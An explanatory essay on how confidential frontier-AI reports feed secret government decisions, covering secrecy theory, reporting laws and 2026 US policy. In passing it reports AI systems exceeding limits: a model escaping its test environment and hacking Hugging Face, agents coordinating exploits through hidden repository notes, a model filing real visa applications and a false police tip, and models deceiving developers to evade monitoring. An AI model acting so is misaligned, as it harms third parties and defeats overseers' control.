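# Confidential industry reports as the basis for secret government decisions about transformative AI

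## What is the worry about secret decisions on AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change the economy, security or politics on the scale of an industrial revolution. The systems nearest to it are frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The companies that train them are called frontier developers, and the best known are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A frontier developer tests a model before releasing it, so it learns about the model's capabilities long before outsiders can. It may give some of what it learns to a government body in a confidential report, meaning safety or capability information shared on terms that keep it from the public.

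Critics worry that a few officials could use a confidential industry report to make a decision that affects everybody, while voters, judges and most legislators have no idea what prompted the decision or even that it was made. Defenders make an argument much older than AI, which is that some dangers develop faster than legislatures can act, and some grow worse when people talk about them.

### From a finding to a decision

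The sequence begins when a company's staff test an unreleased model and discover that it can do something dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or coaching a novice through making a biological weapon. For a while, nobody outside the company knows. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, guessed in April 2025 that a frontier capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he expected company leaders to keep the most powerful systems secret even longer, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and a forced shutdown.

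Then the company tells the government, perhaps because a law or agreement requires it to, or because it wants help protecting the model from foreign spies. The finding is now regulator-only knowledge, meaning that only the company and a few officials have it. Which officials have it can change without much notice. In the United States, a Commerce Department centre called CAISSI (CAISI until autumn 2026) tests frontier models. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

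A small group of senior officials, the executive circle, then sees the information and decides what to do. Kokotajlo expects company leaders to join them and the group to consult few outside experts, since each additional person might leak. The public learns of the decision afterwards, perhaps when a product disappears or a newspaper obtains a memo, and in the worst case it never does.

Parts of this sequence happened publicly in 2026. Anthropic had built a model, Mythos, that was unusually good at attacking software. Just Security described how the company, instead of releasing it, gave access to a handful of critical-infrastructure providers and committed $100 million to help them strengthen their systems. The government came to see the model as a national security risk, and the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access from roughly 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's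 *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Because the existence of Mythos was public, the case supports the early steps of the worry much better than the last one. But a case the public never learned about would leave no press reports, so the lack of a known example is only weak evidence that none exists.

### Three kinds of decision

An emergency measure is a binding step that officials take before the usual procedure is complete, to address a danger they consider immediate. The Commerce Department took one on 12 June 2026, when it required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

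A megaproject is a state-led or state-financed programme to build advanced AI on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes the extreme version, in which the government brings all work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at all mental work) into one project under its direct control. The US government could do this through the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the executive compel companies to accept national defence contracts. The law also gives the President authority over the distribution of materials and services, which might in practice amount to a ban on frontier training outside the project.

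A development halt is an order or agreement that stops the training, internal use or release of a model. In late July 2026, US lawmakers called for something close to this, a government-controlled "kill-switch", as reported in SiliconANGLE's *White House AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). They were responding to an incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

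Some of these decisions are easier to hide than others. Customers notice within hours when a popular model stops working. A megaproject needs sites, electricity and a large workforce for years, so officials could hide its purpose more easily than its existence. Halting a model that no outsider has heard of might leave no public sign.

### What exactly is secret?

Critics and defenders of secrecy often don't say what is being kept secret. It may be the finding that a certain model can do a certain dangerous thing. It may be the evidence, such as test results and transcripts, which an outsider would need to check the finding and an attacker might use to repeat it. It may also be the government's decision, or the decision's legal basis, meaning the statute or constitutional power on which officials rely.

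The evidence, the finding or the decision can be secret while the others are public. In 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing information about its safety tests, so the product was public but the finding was not. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* complained that, in the meantime, outsiders could not tell whether the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. With an emergency order, the public might know the decision and the finding in outline but have none of the evidence.

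The case for secrecy is strongest for the evidence, because a transcript of a successful attack can also serve as instructions for carrying out another. It looks weakest for the legal basis, because a foreign rival or a criminal gains little from knowing which statute an official cited, while a court or a legislator can hardly object without knowing it.

US practice in 2026 does not follow that ranking. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework that lets companies give the government a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. The companies at a White House meeting in early August agreed to the framework, but the administration did not plan to publish it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The public does not know the thresholds, the models covered or the "trusted partners" who get early access.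 Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, and the benchmarking behind that decision may be classified. The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, its participants and its legal authority, and then sued (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). At the end of October, the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it made in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

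The framework is voluntary and, according to published accounts, does not require anyone to halt anything. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, nonetheless told readers to see it as a "de facto licensing regime". Outsiders cannot easily judge whether he is right, and that difficulty is typical of what the critics object to.

### Shallow and deep secrecy

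Protect Democracy could sue for the framework because it knew the framework existed. The legal scholar David Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) builds a theory on whether people know that a secret exists. A state secret is shallow if ordinary citizens understand that the government is denying them relevant information and can make some estimate of its content. It is deep if a small group of similarly placed officials conceals its existence from the public and from other officials, so that outsiders cannot learn about, check or influence what the group does with the information. Pozen took the terms from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who applied them to private dealings in 1988. For example, a boss's closed meeting about an employee's performance is a shallow secret if she knows it took place and a deep one if she has no idea that it did.

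Pozen places secrets on a continuum between the extremes according to how many people know of them, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. His running example is a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If a handful of Justice Department lawyers are told of the plan, the outcome may change, because their first duty is to enforce the law, which forbids assassination. A small group deciding about a frontier model would likewise behave differently if it included a sceptical scientist or a member of the opposition party.

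Timing is the measure most relevant to AI. If the public learns of the plot to kill the prime minister only after it succeeds, Pozen still counts the plot as a deep secret, because nobody outside had a chance to influence it. He allows that delayed disclosure may sometimes be the best option in practice. But by his measure, publishing a full and honest account a month after a decision does not make the decision a shallow secret.

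Whether a secret counts as deep or shallow also depends on how broadly one describes it, a problem for which Pozen admits he has no general solution. During the Second World War, every American could assume that the government was developing weapons, but hardly anyone could have guessed at an atomic bomb. Pozen would classify the bomb programme by asking whether what people knew gave them meaningful warning of what they did not. The same doubt applies to the 2026 framework. Everyone who follows the subject knows that officials review frontier models in private, but this would give no real notice that they had, for example, secretly stopped one or begun to take over a company's research.

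Pozen concludes that there are good arguments for keeping some state secrets, but that they are much harder to extend to deep secrets. Citizens can contest a shallow secret by filing a lawsuit or pressing a representative for a hearing, but they can't contest a deep one because they don't suspect it exists. He expects deep secrets to arise mostly in national security and mostly in the executive branch, since rival parties in a legislature have an incentive to expose each other. The kind of AI decisions at issue here are executive decisions about national security.

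### Thompson's dilemma

Shallow secrecy still leaves a problem that the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Some policies that a democracy may want "could not be carried out as effectively or at all" if they were public (quoted in Mokrosinska, *Necessary but Illegitimate*, 2022). Yet citizens cannot authorise a policy that the government hides from them, and debating it openly may destroy it. Thompson's line that "the act of evaluating defeats the policy" is a starting point for *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009).

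Suppose a model has found a flaw in the software that banks use to pay one another, and officials want the developer to withhold the model until the banks have fixed the flaw. To judge whether the restriction is reasonable, people would want to know how serious the flaw is and where it lies, but making those details public would also reveal them to thieves.

Dorota Mokrosinska, a political philosopher at Leiden, thinks that necessity does not make such secrecy legitimate. It may vindicate officials, in the sense that they did what they had to do, but they still exceed their democratic authority. She adds that secrecy cuts off debate at the worst moment, when people disagree about whether there is an emergency. In the case of AI, people constantly disagree about this. Mark Chinen, a law professor, raises the opposite problem. Citizens need accurate information for their consent to mean anything,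 but disclosing it can end access to its source, as the American codebreakers who read Japanese diplomatic messages before Pearl Harbor understood. A frontier developer whose confidential reports appear in the newspapers may write less candid ones.

Citizens can resolve part of the dilemma by publicly approving the rules of secrecy while individual secrets stay closed. Pozen, drawing on Thompson, calls this second-order publicity, and the published order on classifying US documents is an example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Immanuel Kant similarly held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not survive being made public. This test applies to the principle, so the details can stay confidential. But people who approve a general rule may not foresee what it will hide. Americans accepted wartime secrecy, and the government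 used it to conceal radiation experiments on human subjects that almost nobody would have expected.

### The two arguments in premises

The worry can be written as five premises and a conclusion.

- W1. Frontier developers discover dangerous or decisive capabilities before anyone else does, and they share some of these discoveries only with a few officials.
- W2. Officials who hold such knowledge alone can launch emergency measures, megaprojects or development halts that legislators, courts and the public are in no position to contest.
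- W3. A small closed group judges these matters worse than a group open to outside challenge, and it is more tempted to abuse its position.
- W4. Some of the resulting decisions are so hard to reverse that disclosure afterwards comes too late.
- W5. A decision of this size has democratic authority only if the public or its representatives had a real chance to contest it.
- Conclusion: governments should not take such decisions on the basis of confidential reports without public or legislative debate.

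The opposing argument has the same form.

- C1. Some AI dangers could cause grave harm within hours or days, before a legislature can debate them.
- C2. Publicity can increase the danger, by teaching attackers or by spurring rivals to race.
- C3. Companies report earlier and more fully when they trust officials to keep the reports confidential.
- C4. Officials can act under powers that a legislature granted in advance, and can answer for their acts later.
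- C5. In a crisis, waiting or publishing is likely to do more harm than a mistaken decision that a later review can correct.
- Conclusion: in a crisis a small group should be free to decide quickly and in confidence, and to give its reasons afterwards.

W3 is less obvious than it sounds. Pozen lists the usual reasons for believing it: secrecy mutes dissent, amplifies existing biases and gives officials opportunities for personal or partisan gain. Kokotajlo guesses that opening up companies' safety arguments would bring ten to a thousand times more brainpower to bear on them. But Mokrosinska cites research on the European Council of Ministers and the Swiss parliament suggesting that meeting in private can produce franker discussion and better arguments. The people in those meetings, however, represented opposing governments and parties. A group of like-minded executive officials may not disagree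 enough to get the same benefit from privacy.

The two conclusions can both be right about different decisions. C1 is clearly strong for an emergency measure against a cyberattack, but very weak for a megaproject that would take years, because a few weeks of debate would add little delay by comparison. W4 is generally weaker for the emergency measure and stronger for the megaproject, since officials can lift an order to one company far more easily than they can dismantle a national programme. The hard cases are decisions that are both urgent and lasting, such as the American bank rescues of 2008.

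Even people who share the worry disagree about C2. Kokotajlo used to think openness about AGI would harm humanity by intensifying the race, and he still accepts that openness would let some bad actors learn things sooner. He changed his mind because he now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what American companies are doing even if the American public does not. If he is wrong about either, much of his earlier objection to openness still applies.

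## What do AI companies tell governments that the public does not see?

Frontier developers share some of their discoveries with only a few officials, and in some places the law now requires them to. California has required confidential reports since 1 January 2026, and the European Union has required them from makers of the largest models since August 2025. The US federal government relies mostly on agreements with the companies and has published little of their contents. What triggers a report and who may read it determine how much information reaches only regulators.

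### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with yearly revenues above $500 million. Developers send their reports to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response, through a portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The public can also report incidents there.

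A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), stealing them, or losing control of a model counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The only incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

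If a company finds that its new model can coach a novice through making a biological weapon, the finding does not count as an incident. If the model is still unreleased, the finding belongs in a separate report on internal use, meaning use by the company's own staff and systems. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets, a large developer sends the office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office must restrict access to the summary to staff with a specific need to know.

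The public cannot obtain any of these reports through a records request. The Legislature said that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. CalMatters (2025) reported that incident reports would go to legislators and the governor, perhaps with redactions. But the clause that lets officials share reports covers only incidents and warnings from employees, not the internal-use summaries. From 1 January 2027 the office must also produce an anonymised annual report, but this too covers only incidents, so the law does not ensure that even legislators learn what companies have reported about their unreleased models.

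California requires large developers to publish their general frameworks for managing catastrophic risk and, when they release a model, summaries of their risk assessments. If a developer redacts these documents for reasons such as trade secrets or national security, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as the same concerns allow. This makes the redacted material what Pozen calls a shallow secret, because the public knows that something was withheld.

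SB 53 gives nobody the power to halt a model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is little to a company with revenues in the billions. California's emergency office may also accept a federal reporting rule as a substitute for the state's incident reports, even if that rule doesn't require companies to send California anything. The state could then know less because companies would be reporting confidentially to Washington instead.

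New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company has to report to New York yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with California's law and with Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature had passed but the governor had not yet signed. New York and Illinois both require companies to report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, and allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois would also require independent audits of large developers. The shorter deadline means that officials hear of an incident sooner, probably before the company understands it, but it doesn't get information to the public any faster.

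### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. A company has two weeks to notify the European Commission once it knows that a model will qualify. It must then assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

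A Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets out the details. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each new model by the time it is released, covering the risks they found and how they tested for them. The deadline for a first incident report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some less drastic harms. For a theft of model weights, it is five days.

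The Commission publishes a list of the models with systemic risk. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive, and under the Code a company publishes a summary of its model report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. So the AI Office normally knows far more than European voters do. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to act on this information by fining a company or demanding that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In California, the office that reads the reports has little power to act on them.

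These duties mostly apply to models that a company places on the European market. The Act's preamble exempts a model used only for internal processes if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A developer could keep its best model in-house for months and be largely exempt from these duties.

### The White House and the companies

The main federal channel is the voluntary review under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design the review and a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems. A developer can ask whether its model is capable enough to qualify, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides. The 30 days of government access come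 before the model's release to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose, so officials may see a model before its first outside users do.

The order allows officials to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not require them to inform Congress. It also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing of models, but this assurance is weaker than it seems because agencies keep their existing legal powers. A company that saw the Commerce Department act against Anthropic ten days after the order might well hesitate to decline a voluntary review.

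The August framework for these reviews was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and outsiders know about it only from leaks. According to Nolan, it reportedly covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said that neither condition was clearly defined. Models whose weights anyone can download appear to be left out, although these include the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Officials reportedly asked companies for models that are nearly ready to launch, which would be reviewed by a mix of officials rather than a single agency. If the government later acts on something it saw in a review, outsiders may struggle to find out even which agency knew about it.

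On 29 September, the heads of leading AI companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's name for AI.) Trump has called the accord "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), which suggests that it is not legally binding. On 3 December the White House said that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Auditors could let more people know what is happening inside a company, but only if someone besides the company and the White House can read their findings.

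In October the administration began to describe incident reporting as compulsory. Anthropic had told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and the rest in August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to fill out a practice form, but the form failed to load, so the model found the real one. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, responded that companies must disclose incidents immediately and that doing so was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) notes that the statement named no penalties. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, in charge of building a reporting system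 but discussed no new laws or rules.

The task force also told Anthropic that it expected full transparency towards the public, and Anthropic published an account the same day, without details about the government agencies involved. So officials do not always prefer secrecy. But these incidents were over, the State Department said that nobody had compromised its systems, and the company was embarrassed more than the government. Officials would have stronger reasons to stay quiet about a continuing danger or a capability they wanted for themselves.

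In mid-October the NSA and two civilian agencies published voluntary practices for incidents of this kind. They define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The agencies also created channels for reporting near-misses. The visa applications look like a control incident, but they would probably not meet the narrower definition in California's binding law, since they hurt nobody and apparently involved no deception of the developer.

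Hoefer explains that companies might still resist candour because a good incident report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which would help a plaintiff or a prosecutor as much as a safety researcher. This supports the defenders' claim that companies report more fully in confidence, but it is a reason to keep reports from people who might sue, not from legislators.

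### The centre that tests the models

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, might have been the obvious body to make company secrets public. It has civilian staff, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that it has had working relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic since the Biden administration. By June 2026, however, its freedom to publish was in doubt. It then stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August.

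The public learned of the centre's informal reporting line to the White House when two former officials spoke anonymously to the Associated Press (AP), whose account appears in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed The Information's account of a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months before that, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

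Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring the centre prominence and money. It would benefit from both, since it has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. This account rests on a few anonymous sources, and none of them described an altered finding. But an informal reporting line is hard to check from outside because requests made through it may leave little on paper, while a formal one is set up by a document that Congress can ask for.

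### Objections to the unpublished framework

People who rarely agree about AI regulation disliked the August framework for similar reasons. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepted that the government should protect details that would help an attacker, but saw no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. It added that secrecy makes any outcome look suspect, since outsiders may attribute an approval to cronyism and a refusal to politics. Thierer of the R Street Institute expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach.

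Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stricter rules, worried that the companies would be treated too leniently. In *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Rocco quoted its president, Brad Carson, who compared AI companies to banks and said outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. The comparison is a good argument for publishing the rules but not the results, because the law keeps secret what examiners learn about a particular bank.

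Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, said that companies might be building harmful capabilities that governments then use, and that "we wouldn't know". The other critics mostly want to know how the government judges the companies, but Ibrahim also asks what the government does with what it receives.

Semafor replied that the government was not hiding a way to certify models as safe, because nobody yet knows how to do so, just as nobody could certify an aeroplane in the 1920s. It said the real purpose of the reviews is to give the government advance knowledge of what is coming, which the government would want to keep private because it could help with both cyberattack and cyberdefence.

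The first half of the reply is plausible, given how vague the leaked definitions are. But if the framework contains so little, publishing it would do little harm, and the administration was still refusing to produce key documents at the end of October. The second half supports Ibrahim's point. If officials value the reviews partly for what they reveal about offensive capabilities, the reviews give regulators the kind of exclusive knowledge that critics fear, however little the framework contains.

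### Models that nobody outside can test

Once a company releases a model, customers, academics and rivals test it and may find something that the company's safety report left out. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model, so everything officials know about it comes from the company, unless the company gives them access. Companies are also the first to use their most capable models. A system that could automate much of AI research would be valuable to its developer long before release, and the developer might prefer never to release it.

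The OpenAI breach of Hugging Face began with activity that outsiders had no way of noticing until AI agents reached another company's systems. At a security conference in August, OpenAI researchers traced the breach back to early May, according to an account that Nolan summarised. Agents in tests of an unreleased model had been struggling with security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where agents shared partial exploits and assigned work to one another.

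Sometimes the developer doesn't notice an incident either. Anthropic discovered its incidents only in late September, more than four months after the first visa application. In July, another of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, and the police heard about this from the company in early October. A confidential report can include only what the company has found, so officials who rely on such reports may be poorly informed as well as unaccountable.

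If companies submit models shortly before launch, as reported, the federal framework does not close this gap, because their own staff may already have been using the models for months. Companies would reportedly have to limit employees' access during the review, but only for up to 30 days. Some developers have also made voluntary promises. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) records that Google DeepMind "aim[s]" to inform authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Google DeepMind itself decides whether a model meets those conditions.

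California's quarterly summaries directly address internal use, and they are the reports the state guards most closely. A company must publish a risk assessment only when it makes a model available to a third party, so a developer that never released its strongest system would never have to publish one for it. The law's whistleblower clause does little to inform the public, because it protects staff responsible for assessing these risks if they warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but not if they warn the press. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create more confidential reports at the federal level.

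The table lists the channels as they stood in early December 2026.

| Channel | What companies report, and when | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, incidents | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority | Anonymised annual report from 2027 |
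| California SB 53, internal use | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services staff with a need to know | Nothing |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Incidents within 72 hours | State authorities | Companies' risk frameworks and release reports |
| Illinois SB 315 (passed by the legislature in 2026) | Incidents within 72 hours; independent audits | State authorities | Companies' risk frameworks and release reports |
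| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Model report by release; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | AI Office of the European Commission | List of models; summaries where necessary |
| US order of June 2026 and August framework (voluntary) | Access to the model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | Officials from several agencies | The order, but not the framework |
| Super Intelligence Force (no stated penalties) | Incidents, immediately | White House task force | Whatever the company or the task force discloses |

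## How does exclusive information become power?

A confidential report doesn't reduce a legislature's legal power. Congress can still hold hearings, withhold funding or pass a law that overrides the President, even if no member has read what the companies told the White House. But legislators who don't know what is happening will rarely know when to use these powers. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) developed a theory of how control passes to the better-informed side.

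### Who decides when only one side knows?

They call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". In their theory, a principal has the right to decide, while an agent investigates the options and recommends one. Each either learns exactly what every option would bring or learns nothing. An informed principal picks her favourite. An uninformed principal approves the agent's favourite, because she might do worse by choosing blindly. If neither is informed, nothing happens.

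Let E be the probability that the principal is informed, and e the probability that the agent is. The agent gets his way when he is informed and she isn't, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose the principal is a legislature and the agent is the executive, with invented numbers for illustration. If the executive is informed 90% of the time and the legislature 60%, the executive effectively decides in 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of cases. If confidentiality cuts the legislature's chance of being informed to 5%, the executive decides in 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of cases, so control shifts from the legislature to the executive without any change in the law.

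How much the legislature loses depends on how closely its aims match the executive's. Let B be what the legislature gains from its own favourite option, and α the fraction of B that it gains on average from the executive's favourite. Before subtracting the cost of investigating, the legislature's expected gain is EB + (1 − E)eαB. If α is 0.9, the fall in E from 0.6 to 0.05 reduces this gain from 0.92B to 0.82B. If α is 0.3, the gain drops from 0.71B to 0.31B. A legislature therefore loses less from ignorance when it agrees with the executive, but confidential reports also make it harder to find out whether they agree.

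An uninformed principal sometimes has bargaining power. The result above assumes that she would rather have the agent's favourite than nothing. If one of the options would harm her, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent proves that he isn't proposing that one. This works only with what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which she can verify as soon as he shows it to her. With soft information, which she can't verify, the agent can only suggest an option. Test results are soft if officials are allowed to describe them to legislators but not show them, so confidentiality can weaken a legislature's bargaining position as well as limit what it knows.

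The same arithmetic applies to the company and the executive. Officials may have the formal right to halt an AI model, yet depend on its developer for nearly everything they know about it. If the company knows the facts 95% of the time and officials can discover them independently 30% of the time, the company effectively decides in 0.7 × 0.95 = 66.5% of cases. These numbers are again only illustrative, but CAISSI's budget is tiny compared with those of the companies whose models it tests, so the developer may effectively be making secret decisions that appear to come from the executive circle.

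### What officials have reason to hold back

The executive also influences how much the legislature knows. Suppose the agent has early information that would make the principal's own investigation easier, as a briefing on a confidential report would. In the theory, he shares it only if β is greater than e, where β is the value to him of the principal's favourite option as a fraction of the value of his own. With e at 0.9, the executive would brief legislators only if their preferred decision were worth more than 90% as much to it as its own. An executive that likely to know the answer is also likely to get its way with an uninformed legislature, so it has a lot to lose by sharing what it knows.

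An agent who holds the formal right to decide doesn't have this worry, because the principal can't overrule him. By this reasoning, officials with clear legal powers would be more candid than officials who need approval. But Aghion and Tirole doubt that this result would hold in more complicated versions of their theory.

Officials could also mislead a legislature without lying, by choosing which findings to pass on. For example, suppose they run 20 independent tests on a harmless AI model, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A committee that sees only an alarming result and never hears of the other 19 tests will think the model much more dangerous than it is. Officials who want to keep a model in use could instead show only the reassuring results.

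Urgency helps the agent too. In a version of Aghion and Tirole's model where the principal investigates only after receiving a proposal, she checks less and approves sooner the less time she has. An agent whose proposal she would dislike might therefore wait until she has almost no time to check, although the delay could make her suspicious. The executive circle may learn of a dangerous AI capability weeks before it tells anyone else, and legislators would struggle to tell a real emergency from a late briefing. A plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026) calls for an international agreement to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, partly because governments would otherwise have too little time to work out policy.

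### What a secret halt tells outsiders

Voters can't easily tell whether a leader is acting in their interest. *The Credible Executive* (Posner and Vermeule, 2007) points out that an executive with bad motives will make the same statements as one with good motives and offer equally plausible reasons. The two look the same to outsiders who lack the underlying information.

An example with illustrative numbers shows how little a halt reveals on its own. Suppose that 5% of new frontier models are dangerous, and that a confidential test flags 95% of the dangerous ones but also 5% of the safe ones. Nine in ten leaders are sincere and halt every model the test flags and no others. The other one in ten is self-interested, perhaps wanting to help a favoured company, and halts 30% of models regardless of the test result. The table shows the expected results for 20,000 models.

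| Who decides | Dangerous models halted | Safe models halted | All halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere leaders (18,000 models) | 855 | 855 | 1,710 |
| Self-interested leaders (2,000 models) | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Total | 885 | 1,425 | 2,310 |

A citizen who learns only that a leader has halted a model should put the probability that the danger was real at 885/2,310, or about 38%. The probability that the leader is self-interested rises from 10% before the halt to 600/2,310, or about 26%.

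The halt could still have been justified. A 38% chance of danger is nearly eight times the chance for an average model, and most people would want the leader to act on a much smaller chance of a pandemic. Even the sincere leaders are right only half the time, because dangerous models are so rare that false alarms are as common as real ones. If one model in five were dangerous, a halt would indicate real danger about 75% of the time.

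Outsiders could judge a halt much better with a little more information. If leaders had to publish whether the test had flagged the model, and could not forge the result, only 57 of the 600 self-interested halts would follow a positive test. The chance that a leader who halted a flagged model was self-interested would then be about 3%. If instead an independent laboratory repeated the test on a halted model and also flagged it, the chance of real danger would rise from 38% to about 92%, provided that the laboratory's errors were unrelated to those of the original test. Neither remedy requires publishing a transcript that an attacker could use.

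Posner and Vermeule worry most about the opposite error, in which the public distrusts a leader who deserves trust. They consider this as serious as trusting a bad leader, and think legal scholars have largely neglected it. They suggest, among other remedies, that leaders share information with people who have a reason to object. Franklin Roosevelt, for example, put the Republicans Henry Stimson and Frank Knox in charge of the War and Navy Departments, where they could have raised the alarm if his strategy had strayed too far from the public interest. This meant giving up some control over policy. A president who wanted people to believe in a secret danger from AI could do something similar, and a self-interested president would be less willing to.

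### Do small closed groups make worse decisions?

So far this section has described people who know exactly what they are doing with their information, but they may also fool themselves. The psychologist Irving Janis argued in the early 1970s that a group of intelligent people working together can reach the worst possible answer, which he called groupthink. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink*, his original essay was still the magazine's most requested reprint 35 years later. Groupthink seems to fit an executive circle well, since its members share a secret, work under pressure and seldom hear from anyone who disagrees.

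The evidence for groupthink is much weaker than the theory's fame suggests. According to *Groupthink*, a textbook chapter from Montgomery College, fewer than two dozen studies examined groupthink itself between 1972 and 1998, partly because the theory has so many variables that it is hard to test. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed historical cases and laboratory experiments and concluded that the research had "considerable heuristic value". Ray Aldag, who has written several papers on the subject, commented on the Association for Psychological Science's website that virtually no properly executed research supports Janis's model and that much refutes it. People also use the word loosely. The Psychologist, a British magazine, found that writers had blamed groupthink for events as different as the Salem witch trials and Volkswagen's emissions scandal.

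Critics of secret AI decisions can make their case without Janis's theory, however. In the example above, the leaders are sincere and unbiased, yet half of their halts are false alarms. An independent test would expose most of those errors, and secrecy makes such a test less likely. This argument depends on the number of independent checks, so it would apply even to a group whose members argued openly.

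A small group can sometimes check its own work well enough. When some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, their colleagues did the calculations and correctly concluded that it would not. Kokotajlo, who tells this story in his AI Futures Project essay, expects equally serious arguments inside a secret AGI project but with "fewer calculations and more speculation", because there are no known laws of cognition comparable to the laws of physics. If he is right, a closed group of AI experts will find it harder to catch its own mistakes than the physicists did, even if its members are open-minded.

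### How AI researchers expect secrecy to concentrate power

Kokotajlo also explains why a company with a secret AGI would want the White House to know about it. If the company hadn't told the President, a whistleblower might alarm him, and he might shut the project down. If its leaders had already told him that the technology was dangerous and that they needed help to keep it from China, he would probably regard the same whistleblower as a traitor. He would also lack the expertise to judge the company's safety claims. On this account, a confidential report can protect a company from scrutiny.

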